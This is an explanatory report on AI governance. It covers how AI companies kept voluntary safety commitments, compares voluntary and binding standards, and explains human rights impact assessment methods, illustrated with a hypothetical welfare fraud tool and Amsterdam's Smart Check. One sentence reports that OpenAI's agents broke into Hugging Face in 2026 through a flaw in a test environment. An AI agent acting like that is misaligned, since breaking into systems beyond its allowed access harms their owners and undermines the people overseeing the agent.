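The best study of compliance concerns an earlier set of promises that AI companies made to the White House. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the first signatories, in July 2023, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies made eight commitments, including having outsiders test their models through simulated attacks, protecting unreleased model weights, sharing information about risks, and labelling AI-generated images and sound. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented these as a first step while the administration prepared an executive order and sought legislation.

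*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) turns the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and uses it to grade the 16 companies on public evidence that they did what they promised. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent. A zero means that a company published no evidence that counted, and its actual security could be better. Companies have some reason to keep security details private, since publishing them could help a thief. But outsiders can't rely on a company's promise without evidence that it has been kept. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments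 in a form others can verify.

Companies' record on the Seoul commitments is similar. METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline, including xAI, which had published only a draft. IBM, Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu were among those without one.

The study of twelve companies' frameworks mentioned earlier, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, also scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally failed to put a number on the risk they would accept, to say what ability would make them pause, or to look systematically for dangers they hadn't thought of. The first two gaps concern a central promise of the Seoul commitments, which asked companies to define intolerable risk.

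Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments include transparency but set no publication deadline, so neither side could prove its case.

For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, and a panel of independent experts graded the companies in six areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic averaged 2.67 (C+), OpenAI 2.31 (C+) and Google DeepMind 2.08 (C). The other five, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, were in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses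 human abilities.

The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the experts used their own ideas of good practice, as well as the companies' promises, to grade the companies. A different panel might give higher grades. But the index and the White House study, which used different methods, both found wide differences between companies that describe their attitude to safety in very similar terms.

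A serious weakness of all these studies is that they rely mainly on what companies publish. OpenAI had the highest score on the White House commitments in 2025, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove the score was wrong, but a company can explain its safety work well and still miss a dangerous security flaw in its test environment. The studies also can't show what companies would have done without the promises. Some might have published a framework anyway to reassure customers.

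### The instruments side by side

The last column of the table describes a strong shared standard, with the kinds of powers that Türk and some other supporters want. A weaker one would look more like the Paris Declaration.

| | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Declaration | A company's own framework | Binding shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets thresholds | Nobody | Each company | Nobody | Nobody yet; a common framework is to follow | The company | A body outside the companies |
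| Outside testing | Recommended | Promised for severe threats, with no fixed method | An audit of controls, by an auditor the company picks | Where the company finds it appropriate | Varies | Compulsory, by evaluators the company can't choose or dismiss |
| Incident deadlines | None | None | None | None | Rare, unless a law sets one | A fixed number of hours or days |
| Power to stop a release | The company | The company, which promises to use it if the risk is intolerable | The company | The company | The company's leaders | A regulator |
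| Human rights duties | General respect for human rights, with reference to the UN's Guiding Principles | None specific | None | None | Few or none | Continuing due diligence |
| Who can amend the text | G7 governments | No set procedure; companies may change how they comply | The signatories | The signatories | The company | A standards body or regulator, after consultation |
| Sanctions | None | None | None stated; the Federal Trade Commission might act | None | Possible fines under state laws | Fines, or limits on access to the market |

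The table understates the voluntary texts in one respect, because a company can be subject to several at once. OpenAI has signed in Seoul, Washington and Paris, reports to the OECD, has its own framework and follows the EU's Code. But most of the empty cells stay empty even when the texts are combined. None of the four joint texts sets a deadline for reporting incidents or lets anyone outside the company hold back a model.

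### What voluntary frameworks do better

Voluntary texts are quick to produce. The executives signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei published his September essay, and the Paris Declaration followed less than six weeks later. ISO's committees work much more slowly. Legislative proposals can also become outdated. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, considers the AI proposals of an earlier congressional task force "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.

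However, companies do not always deliver on their promises on time. In Seoul they gave themselves nine months to publish a document, but a month after the deadline METR could not count two fifths of them as having done so. Companies can also weaken their own rules quickly. Anthropic could remove its pause pledge without asking a legislature, and a board under financial pressure could remove something more important over a weekend.

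The technical detail in company frameworks is a more solid advantage. The people who write them have seen models that nobody else has used, and they often know which tests no longer work. A government that had started from nothing in 2023 would probably have written worse rules. Much of the present system began with company frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Seoul commitments then asked other companies to do the same, and the EU's Code and California's law now build on such frameworks.

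The joint texts have hardly any of this detail, because companies with policies as different as those of Meta, Anthropic and xAI had to agree on every sentence. They were never likely to agree on a precise test for dangerous cyber ability, for example. The advantage of the joint texts is that more companies join. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code and opposes reviews that could delay a release, yet in Washington it promised to have an outsider assess its controls. Zhipu joined the commitments made in Seoul. A demanding standard might have attracted neither company, and journalists and customers can question a company about even a vague promise.

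Voluntary frameworks also leave room to experiment, which matters while the science is so new. Anthropic is trying several levels of access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI has given different organisations different questions. Desai describes another experiment, in which the American accountants' professional body and the certification company AIUC combine a conventional audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

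In SaferAI's study, a company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 52 per cent, while the best actual score was 35 per cent. This suggests that experimenting has produced useful ideas, as supporters of voluntary frameworks claim, but that companies have been slow to copy each other's. A shared standard could require practices that at least one competitor already uses, which would make it hard for the others to argue that those practices are impossible.

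A shared standard needn't specify every method. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than exact rules on how to build a model. Regulators could set the results a developer must show, the deadlines for reporting incidents and the conditions for outside testing, while letting companies choose their own tools and exceed the requirements.

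Without a minimum of this kind, stricter enforcement of voluntary promises could encourage companies to make vaguer ones. If a regulator can fine a company for running 50 tests after it promised 300, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise "appropriate testing" next time. A careful developer that published a number would then face more legal risk than a competitor that published none.

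## How a human rights impact assessment is carried out

The commitments that frontier developers have signed contain little about how to identify whose rights a system harms. Human rights specialists have developed fairly detailed methods for this, mostly for ordinary companies and government offices rather than AI laboratories.

In a hypothetical example, an assessment examines a welfare office's plan to buy a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. Of the office's 100,000 claimants, 90,000 belong to the country's majority and 10,000 to an ethnic minority. In a test on last year's claims, the tool wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the majority (1,800 people) and 5 per cent of the minority (500 people). The office plans to stop payments to anyone the tool flags until an investigator has checked the claim.

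### Four methods

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, sets out a four-part method in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The team first analyses the system and its setting, roughly estimates the possible harm and decides whether a fuller assessment is worthwhile. It then consults people the system may affect, assesses the risks in detail, and plans how to deal with them.

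The Danish Institute for Human Rights (2016) wrote a toolkit for companies. It has five phases, from planning to reporting, which a company can repeat. The institute adapted the method to digital products in 2020.

The Dutch method, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), is a questionnaire that a team fills in together. Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) is the second version, which is shorter and matches the EU AI Act's requirements for such assessments.

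ISO/IEC 42005 is a technical standard that gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society (ISO, 2025). It comes from the same committee system as the certifiable standard on managing AI risks.

| Method | Intended users | Steps | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Public bodies and companies | Context-based risk analysis; consultation; risk and impact assessment; mitigation plan | Also covers democracy and the rule of law |
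| Danish guidance | Companies with digital products | Planning; data collection; impact analysis; mitigation; reporting | Ranks harms by severity first |
| FRAIA | Mainly Dutch government bodies | Why; what; how; human rights; conclusion | Includes the legal test for limiting a right |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | How and when to assess, and how to document the results | Fits into a company's existing system for managing AI risk |

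None of the four is binding in itself. ISO/IEC 42005 has the broadest scope because it covers effects on society that don't involve anyone's rights. This makes it easy to combine with a company's other procedures. But if nobody has to name the right involved, a company can more easily treat a stopped benefit payment as an inconvenience rather than a human rights issue.

### Describing the system and finding the people it affects

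The team first writes down what the tool does, which data it uses, who sees the result and what happens next. In HUDERIA, the team looks for risk factors in the field where the organisation will use the system, in how the developer built it, and in the conditions of its use. For the welfare office, these might be a history of discrimination against the minority, training data from old investigations, and officials who have no time to question a flag.

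How an office uses a tool can matter more than the software. A flag that puts a file on an official's desk does far less damage than one that stops a payment, even if the same program produces both flags. Developers still share the responsibility, because a tool that is wrong more often about a minority group is faulty before anyone uses it. Gerards and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that unwanted effects always come from the way people use an algorithm, but their argument is a good reason to examine the office as closely as the tool. Teams that use FRAIA have to record whether staff can overrule the result, whether the organisation might later use the tool for another purpose, and how it would stop using the tool.

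The rights-holders include people other than the claimants. If the office stops a mother's payments, her children also go without food. Other people may be entitled to benefits but never apply because they have heard that the office accuses people like them of fraud.

Harms like these are hard to predict for a new product. *Phase 3* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), the part of the Danish guidance on analysing impacts, includes a technique for predicting them from the consultancy BSR. The assessors choose a plausible future development, list its direct effects and then the effects of those effects, and compare the whole list with the rights in international treaties. For the welfare office, a direct effect is a stopped payment, which might lead to a loan at a very high interest rate and then to an eviction.

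The team then links each harm to a named right. A stopped payment affects the rights to social security and an adequate standard of living. The higher error rate for the minority affects the right to equal treatment, and the office's use of personal records affects the right to privacy. A claimant who can't find out why the office suspects her may have lost her right to a fair procedure. Once it has named the right, the team can draw on decades of court rulings and expert interpretation, and is less likely to overlook a harm that the software team finds uninteresting.

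FRAIA teams first brainstorm all the rights that an algorithm might affect and then keep only those it could realistically affect. This saves time, but the team should record why it dropped each right, since a rare harm can look unrealistic to people who have never experienced it.

### Consultation and how it fails

Claimants know things that the office doesn't, such as how long a family can manage without a payment or whether people understand its letters. Kernell and Veiberg therefore consider it essential to talk with affected people, or with organisations that represent them, when judging severity. They also warn that people's own impressions aren't conclusive. A person may blame an algorithm for something it didn't do, or be unaware that one has harmed her.

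The other methods require less consultation. Under HUDERIA, the team can decide whether to consult anyone. FRAIA includes a question about how affected people can have a say, but its required core team is a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English text of FRAIA's first version, lists a citizen panel and an interest group as participants in only one of its four parts. An office that did not want to hear from claimants could therefore follow either method and consult them very little.

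An office that does want to hear from them can still choose the wrong people. Suppose it runs a trial and then surveys 200 claimants at random. Only 500 of the 100,000 claimants are wrongly flagged members of the minority, so the chance that the survey reaches none of them is:

(1 − 500/100,000)^200 = 0.37

The office would have more than a one-in-three chance of entirely missing the group with the highest error rate. It should seek out members of that group, for example through advice centres, and talk to people whom investigators have wrongly accused.

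Claimants may be afraid to criticise the office that pays their rent, and an online questionnaire misses those without internet access. The most common failure is probably consulting claimants too late. Once the office has signed the contract, they can influence the wording of a letter but not whether the office uses the tool.

A frontier developer has a much harder task, because its models may affect almost anyone. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025), a paper with several Google co-authors, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues point out that consultation on this scale takes a lot of money and specialist skill, and that most of the people consulted know much less about the technology than the company does. They also think people speak less freely if they expect others to scrutinise their words for years, and propose accepting anonymised summaries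 as evidence of consultation.

Anonymity makes sense for claimants who are afraid to be named, but a company could also use a summary of what participants said to hide that it ignored them all. It could reduce suspicion of this by publishing what they asked for, what it changed as a result, and why it rejected their other requests.

### Three ways to rank the same errors

The welfare office now has to decide what to fix first. It could count the people harmed, compare the error rates of the two groups, or judge how severe the harm is, and each approach favours a different measure.

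| Approach | What stands out | Measure it favours | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people | 1,800 of the 2,300 wrongly flagged people (78 per cent) belong to the majority | Cut the majority's error rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent | 450 fewer wrong flags |
| Comparing rates | The tool is 2.5 times as likely to wrongly flag a member of the minority | Cut the minority's error rate from 5 to 2 per cent | 300 fewer wrong flags, and equal rates |
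| Judging severity | Some people lose their only income | Keep paying until an investigator has confirmed the fraud | As many wrong flags, but all 2,300 people keep their income |

The office should begin with the third measure because it prevents hunger and eviction in both groups and doesn't require changing the software. That measure isn't enough, because the tool would still put members of the minority under suspicion more often without good reason, which may be unlawful discrimination even if nobody loses any money. The second measure should therefore come next, before the first, although it helps fewer people.

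Kernell and Veiberg suggest rating a harm's scope, its scale and how hard it is to put right from A, the most severe, to C. Scope is A if the harm affects more than half of an identifiable group, B if 10 to 50 per cent, and C if less than 10 per cent. Separate thresholds apply to the share of the whole population affected. If a harm affects only 0.1 per cent of a platform's users but those users make up 25 per cent of a religious minority, Kernell and Veiberg treat the 25 per cent figure as more relevant.

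At the welfare office, 2 per cent of the majority and 5 per cent of the minority would both be rated C for scope. An assessor who looked only at the letters would miss the difference between the groups. The rating also depends on how the assessor defines a group. If 300 of the 500 wrongly flagged members of the minority were seasonal workers, and the minority had 1,000 such workers, the tool would have wrongly flagged 30 per cent of them and the rating would rise to B. Irregular incomes might be the cause of the whole problem. Kernell and Veiberg offer their table as only one suggestion, and stress that severity is a matter of judgement with no universal threshold.

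The harm would rate at least B for scale because the office is cutting off money for basic needs, and A for anyone whose health would suffer seriously. The office can easily correct a late payment but can't easily restore a lost home.

### Why severity comes before likelihood

Many companies rank risks by giving each one a score for severity and another for likelihood, then multiplying the two. Suppose the welfare office scores both from 1 to 5. Late payment gets 2 for severity and 5 for likelihood, since it happens to nearly everyone the tool wrongly flags. Eviction gets 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood:

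- late payment: 2 × 5 = 10
- eviction: 5 × 1 = 5

Because of the multiplication, the office would deal with late payments before evictions, since late payments are much more common, even though it can fix them with a bank transfer. But if just one wrongly flagged person in 500 were evicted, four or five people would lose their homes every year.

The figures also look more precise than they are. A score of 5 means only that eviction is in the worst category, not that it is two and a half times as bad as a late payment. The ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the office had scored eviction at 100, eviction would have come out far ahead.

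The UN Guiding Principles put severity first because they address the risk to people rather than to the company. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer poses little risk to a company's profits, however badly it treats her. The principles give the same priority to harms that would become impossible to put right if a company waited. Kernell and Veiberg use likelihood as a second criterion when a company faces several severe harms.

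An organisation has to consider likelihood somehow, or it might spend its whole budget on a disaster that will almost certainly never happen. Multiplying likelihood by severity would work well with a reliable scale of harm, but there is no agreed way to compare late payments with lost homes. A sensible compromise is to require some protection against every harm in the worst category, then use likelihood to decide how much to spend on each. HUDERIA leaves the choice to its users. It lists probability alongside the three elements of severity and permits scoring systems, but suggests that teams take account of grave harms to small numbers of people.

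Companies use the Danish severity rating to decide what to fix first, but the rating in the Dutch FRAIA helps a government decide whether it may go ahead with an algorithm. The FRAIA team considers how important the affected aspect of a right is and how much the algorithm infringes on it, then rates the infringement as serious, medium or light. The more serious the infringement, the more effective the algorithm has to be and the harder the organisation has to look for alternatives.

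### The legal test for limiting a right

Human rights law forbids some things absolutely, including torture and slavery. Governments may limit most other rights, such as privacy, if they meet four conditions:

1. Legality: a clear and public law permits the limit.
2. Legitimate aim: the limit serves a purpose that human rights law accepts, such as public safety or the protection of other people's rights.
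3. Necessity: the measure helps to achieve the aim, and nothing less intrusive would do the job about as well.
4. Proportionality: the benefit is important enough to justify the harm to the people affected.

The welfare office would probably meet the second condition easily, because fraud takes money from a system that other people need. But it would first have to find a law that lets it profile claimants with these data, and a general power to pay benefits might not be enough.

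Necessity would be harder to show. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the tool flags 700 of them along with the 2,300 it flags wrongly. Investigators who checked 3,000 claims at random would find only about 30 frauds, so the tool clearly works. But a simple comparison with tax records might find 600 frauds and wrongly flag 200 people. The tool would then catch 100 more frauds than the comparison but wrongly flag 2,100 more people, or 21 for each extra fraud. The office could hardly call the tool necessary unless those 100 cases were extremely serious.

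In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined records from several agencies to pick out people who might be committing benefit fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law authorizing SyRI didn't fairly balance that aim against privacy, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

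The last condition requires judgement. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can weigh cost savings against privacy in a fully rational way. They advise the team to list the interests on each side and record its reasons, so that others can at least see what it considered important.

This weighing is compatible with the Guiding Principles, under which a company can't offset harm to human rights with good works elsewhere, because the two rules apply to different arguments. A government may argue that a limit on privacy is the least harmful way to stop a particular kind of fraud, but a company can't excuse wrongful accusations by its fraud tool by pointing to the free software it gives schools. Allison-Hope and colleagues note that even if the benefits justify going ahead, the company still has to deal with the harm.

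### When the right conclusion is not to deploy

The assessment should end in refusal if a law prohibits the system, if the system needs a law permitting it and none exists, or if a less harmful method works about as well. It should also end in refusal if the system doesn't work well enough, or if a severe harm remains after every practical improvement. FRAIA tells the team to stop and start over if it can't justify the infringement given how well the algorithm works and how necessary it is.

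The Council of Europe has a list of "zero questions" about whether an AI system is a suitable solution. One is whether the organisation has enough people and equipment to control the risks. Suppose the welfare office has ten investigators, who each complete five cases a week. If the tool flagged 3,000 claims at once, the last claimant would wait 60 weeks for a decision. Payments would be stopped while claimants waited, so the office couldn't responsibly use even a much more accurate tool.

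A team may find it hard to reject a system after its employer has spent two years and several million euros on it. Allison-Hope and colleagues want companies to replace a culture that only looks for a way to launch with one that accepts rejection as a normal result. Assessing early will probably help more than changing the culture. An office that assesses a tool before inviting bids from suppliers loses very little if it rejects the tool. Gerards and colleagues similarly warn teams not to leave the assessment until just before a delivery deadline.

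### Measures, responsibility and remedy

If the organisation goes ahead, it needs a measure for each harm and a person who must carry it out. In HUDERIA, the team looks first for a way to avoid the harm, then for ways to reduce it, restore the person's previous situation or, as a last resort, pay compensation. The welfare office's plan might look like this:

| Harm | Right | Measure | Person responsible | Remedy |
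|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office stops payments after a wrong flag | Social security; adequate standard of living | Continue payments until an investigator confirms the fraud | Head of payments | Back pay within three days, and compensation for resulting debts |
| The tool wrongly flags the minority more often | Equal treatment | Find the data that cause the difference, correct them and test again | Head of data | A new review of earlier flags |
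| A claimant can't challenge the suspicion | Fair procedure | Explain the reasons by letter and offer help by telephone and in person | Head of appeals | A new decision by another official |
| Other agencies learn of an unproven suspicion | Privacy | Share nothing before the investigation ends | Head of records | Deletion of the record by every agency that received it |

The last harm is easy to underestimate. Kernell and Veiberg describe how one system's mistake can spread to others. For example, a refusal of credit can lower a person's score elsewhere, which makes it harder to get insurance and then a job. A fraud marker could do similar damage long after the office has resumed payments.

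The supplier of the tool has responsibilities too. If it knew about the higher error rate for the minority and didn't tell the office, it would be contributing to the harm. A supplier whose product is only linked to a harm can become a contributor if it learns of the harm and does nothing.

Someone with the authority to do so then has to accept or reject the remaining risks. In FRAIA, this is the politician or senior official in charge, so the data scientist doesn't end up making a political decision. HUDERIA's criteria for good consultation include publishing the findings and the plan. The welfare office could publish the error rates, the measures and the posts responsible for them, but withhold the exact signs of fraud that the tool looks for. It should also plan when to assess the tool again.

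### Data protection assessments and bias audits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The welfare office would need one. The assessors would check whether the tool uses more data than necessary, who can see the data, how long the office keeps them and how well it protects them.

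The regulation refers to rights and freedoms in general, so a good data protection assessment can also cover discrimination. But the assessment starts from the use of personal data, and assessors often concentrate on privacy and security. The office could collect little data, store it securely and still leave a family without food. A system that used no personal data, such as one that decides which neighbourhoods get a health clinic, would not need a data protection assessment. In FRAIA, a data protection assessment is a separate step that reuses some of the same answers. The Danish and HUDERIA methods treat privacy as one right among many, and an assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 covers the effects of an AI system as a whole.

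A bias audit is narrower still. The auditor compares a system's results for different groups and would report that the fraud tool's error rate is 2.5 times as high for the minority as for the majority. This is essential evidence for an assessment under any of the four methods. But the office could eliminate the difference by making the tool worse for the majority. If the tool wrongly flagged 5 per cent of both groups, an auditor who looked only at the ratio would record an improvement, even though the number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 2,300 to 5,000.

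### Who should do the assessment

An organisation's own staff know how its systems work and can change them, but they may want the project to succeed. Outside consultants bring experience from other cases, but usually depend on the organisation for information and payment. A mixed team is therefore better than either alone, and it needs at least one person who can delay the project.

For FRAIA, Gerards and colleagues recommend that a group of four to seven people meet in person under a discussion leader. They suggest two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with legal research in between. The meetings take 20 to 35 working hours in total, a modest amount of time for a system that will be used to judge 100,000 people. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 15 projects at Dutch government organisations. According to NL Digital Government, one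 lesson was that the discussion leader must be objective but needn't come from outside. Many organisations also had difficulty deciding which algorithms needed an assessment.

HUDERIA includes a step in which assessors consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, a team of well-paid officials may not know that a two-week delay can lead to eviction. The best response to such a gap is to add someone with that knowledge to the team.

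General-purpose models are difficult to assess. Gerards and colleagues write that an organisation using an outside supplier's model usually can't know what data it was trained on, how the training went or what bias it contains. They also consider a clear purpose important for the assessment, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The welfare office could test such a model on the claims it handles, but it couldn't find every weakness.

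The developer and the deployer each need to do part of the assessment. A frontier developer should assess the uses it can foresee, test the model in different languages and for different groups, and give its customers the results. Each deployer should then assess its own use. If the developer won't provide the information, the deployer has a good reason not to buy the model.

### What AI tools can and cannot do

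Assessors increasingly use AI themselves. *No Walkovers*, an article by Rowena Rodrigues for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, lists uses such as searching records, mapping the people a project affects, finding gaps in the evidence and drafting reports. Using AI this way could make a thorough assessment affordable for a small team.

Rodrigues warns that AI tools can invent facts, overlook harms that nobody has documented and miss people who rarely appear in digital records. Suppose the welfare office has 5,000 complaint letters and asks a model to summarise them. If 12 letters come from deaf claimants who can't use the telephone appeals line, the model may leave them out because there are so few. A person who checked 100 letters at random would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing any of the 12. The assessors should ask the model to search for letters that describe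 rare and severe harms, then read those letters themselves.

Rodrigues also argues that only people should decide whose concerns take priority. Newer models may make fewer factual mistakes, but they can't be accountable to a claimant who loses her home. She wants a human assessor to be in charge of every stage, with the power and knowledge to overrule the tool, rather than only approve its report at the end. The team should record which tool and version it used, which harms the tool identified, who checked them and whether that person agreed.

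If a frontier developer uses the model being assessed to review that model's own advice to claimants, the model may miss the same harms it missed when giving the advice. The developer should at least use a different company's model for the review, and have people review the most severe cases.

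## Keeping the assessment going after release

An assessment that ends before release relies on old records, a test version of the software and guesses about how staff will use it. The welfare office in the example could carry out its whole plan and still find, a year later, that the tool was wrongly flagging a different group of people. Amsterdam had a similar experience when it tried a welfare tool on real applications.

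### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to flag social assistance applications that needed further investigation. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, describe it as an attempt to break with a decade of discriminatory algorithms. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the program learned from historical data and used 15 data points, and an employee checked its results.

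The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine". In its simplest form, such a model adds up a separate score for each data point:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a starting value, each x is a fact about the application, and each f is a rule the program has learned for turning that fact into points. An official can see exactly how much each fact added, which makes a result easier to explain, but the result can still be unfair. The city left out sensitive characteristics, but ordinary facts can stand in for them. For instance, recent migrants may have moved house more often, so a rule about past addresses could affect them most.

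The city checked its model for this kind of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. Early versions unfairly targeted migrants and men, so the city reweighted the training data, which means that it made some old cases count for more than others. A common formula for this is:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

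Suppose a city has 3,000 old cases, and officials labelled 900 of them (30 per cent) as worth investigating. They gave this label to 400 of 1,000 migrants and 500 of 2,000 Dutch nationals. Each labelled migrant gets a weight of 0.75 and each labelled Dutch national a weight of 1.2. With weights calculated the same way for the other cases, the label now applies to 30 per cent of each group.

When Amsterdam tried the corrected model on real applications, the bias turned against Dutch nationals and women, according to a second-hand account on the blog The Digital Speaker. The Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms the bias against women in the pilot, but describes biases that "remained" rather than new ones. Reweighting could reverse a bias in several ways. If past officials had been prejudiced against migrants but some of the difference between migrants and others was real, equal weights would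 overcorrect. New applicants may also differ from old ones, and correcting for nationality can change the errors for women because the same facts are related to both nationality and gender.

The city scrapped the system after the pilot showed it was neither fair nor effective, according to MIT Technology Review.

If Amsterdam had assessed the model only before release, it would have had a corrected model and an explanation for every score, but no way of knowing whom the model would wrongly flag in practice. Running a pilot also helped, because the city had promised to decide at the end whether the new method was better for its citizens, whereas most tools stay in use until someone objects. A deployer can get the same benefit by setting an expiry date on its approval of a tool.

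### Baselines and indicators

A baseline records how people fared before the tool came into use. Without one, the welfare office couldn't tell whether the tool had caused late rent payments or claimants had already been paying late. The office also needs at least one indicator for each affected right, and a limit at which it must act. The figures below are invented.

| Right | Indicator | Baseline | Result that forces action |
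|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | Payments stopped before an investigator confirms fraud | 0 | Any case |
| Adequate standard of living | Flagged claimants who fall behind with rent within three months | 6 per cent, the same as other claimants | More than 8 per cent |
| Equal treatment | The minority's rate of wrong flags divided by the majority's | 1.0 after correction | More than 1.25 |
| Fair procedure | Appeals that succeed | 20 per cent | More than 30 per cent |
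| Privacy | Agencies that hold an unproven suspicion | 0 | Any case |

In the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that businesses use both quantitative and qualitative indicators, drawing on consultations and complaints as well as statistics. This is sensible because a claimant may be skipping meals to pay her rent on time, and none of the figures in the table would show that.

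Small groups are a problem for every indicator. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two error rates, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an office needs about this many claims from each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a difference between error rates of 2 and 5 per cent takes about 585 people in each group, and between 2 and 3 per cent about 3,800. A quarterly report based on 100 minority claimants could therefore look reassuring even if the tool was discriminating against them.

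The office should also investigate a few randomly chosen claims that the tool didn't flag. Otherwise its investigators will learn nothing about the frauds the tool misses. If the supplier then retrains the tool on their findings, it will keep flagging the same kinds of people.

### Review dates and events that force a new assessment

How often to review depends on how quickly a fault can do damage:

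people harmed = cases per day × extra error rate × days until someone notices

Suppose an update raises the welfare office's overall rate of wrong flags from 2.3 to 4.6 per cent. With 100,000 claims a year, a weekly check would catch the fault after the tool had wrongly flagged about 44 more people, a quarterly check after about 575 and an annual check only after 2,300. The office could run a quick automatic check every week, review all the indicators every quarter and repeat the whole assessment every year.

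Fixed dates catch gradual changes that nobody has noticed. Some events should force a new assessment immediately:

| Event | Why the old assessment may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Errors may shift from one group to another | Repeat the tests by group before switching |
| Access to a new tool | A program that could only flag a claim can now stop a payment | Judge severity again before granting access |
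| A new use or population | Disabled claimants may face harms that nobody considered | Consult them and assess the new use |
| A serious incident | A safeguard has failed | Suspend the affected function and look for similar cases |
| A pattern of complaints | The indicators may be missing a harm | Investigate the pattern, including people who didn't complain |

A full assessment after every small update would be too slow for a model that changes every few weeks. Automatic tests are enough if the results stay within the limits and the system's capabilities haven't changed. But the office must compare each version with the original baseline. If ten updates each raise the error rate by 5 per cent, every one would pass a rule that allows a 10 per cent increase over the previous version, but together they would raise the rate by 63 per cent.

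Someone must be able to switch the tool off without a manager's approval, as with a developer's training runs. A regulator may have this power too. In 2022, the Danish Data Protection Authority suspended the use of Chromebooks and Google Workspace in Helsingør's schools because pupils' personal data might go to Google. A welfare office is unlikely to switch the tool off if claimants would then receive nothing, so it should keep enough trained staff to process urgent claims by hand.

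### Harms that no single deployer can see

The UN human rights office made continuous assessment a central demand of its June 2026 study for the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/62/33). CADE Project's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the office wants due diligence to cover everything from design and training data to monitoring and remedies. The office's recommendations are mainly for states. They include independent audits, monitoring of systems in real use, and published impact assessments, according to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

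The study also recommends that assessors consider group and cumulative harms, not only harms to individuals. If police use face recognition at protests, members of a minority may stop attending, even if the police have arrested nobody and no individual has a decision to appeal. A cumulative harm results from several decisions, each of which may seem minor.

Suppose a woman applies for a job, a flat, a loan and insurance, and each organisation's system wrongly rejects 3 per cent of applicants. If the systems make independent mistakes, the chance that all four wrongly reject her is 0.03⁴, or less than one in a million. If all four rely on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 3 in 100. Each organisation would measure a 3 per cent error rate in both cases, so none could detect the difference on its own.

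The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the UN office also wants due diligence to capture the cumulative effects of multiple AI agents. This is the study's most valuable addition to what deployers can do themselves, but it's hard to carry out. A government that linked everyone's job, housing and credit records to look for such harms would be building something uncomfortably like SyRI, the system a Dutch court stopped in 2020. It would be better for a regulator to send the same invented applicants to all four systems and compare the answers.

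If a government can't effectively reduce serious risks, the study recommends that it prohibit the use or not deploy the system. According to the study, this caution may be necessary in welfare administration, among other areas.

### When a developer cannot foresee every use

The developer of a general-purpose model has less idea what customers will do with it than the developer of a fraud-detection tool does. Customers may use the model to write poems, screen job applicants and summarise medical records, often through other companies' products. The Working Group's report doesn't settle how to assess such a model, since it deals mainly with AI for specific tasks and with organisations that buy AI rather than develop it.

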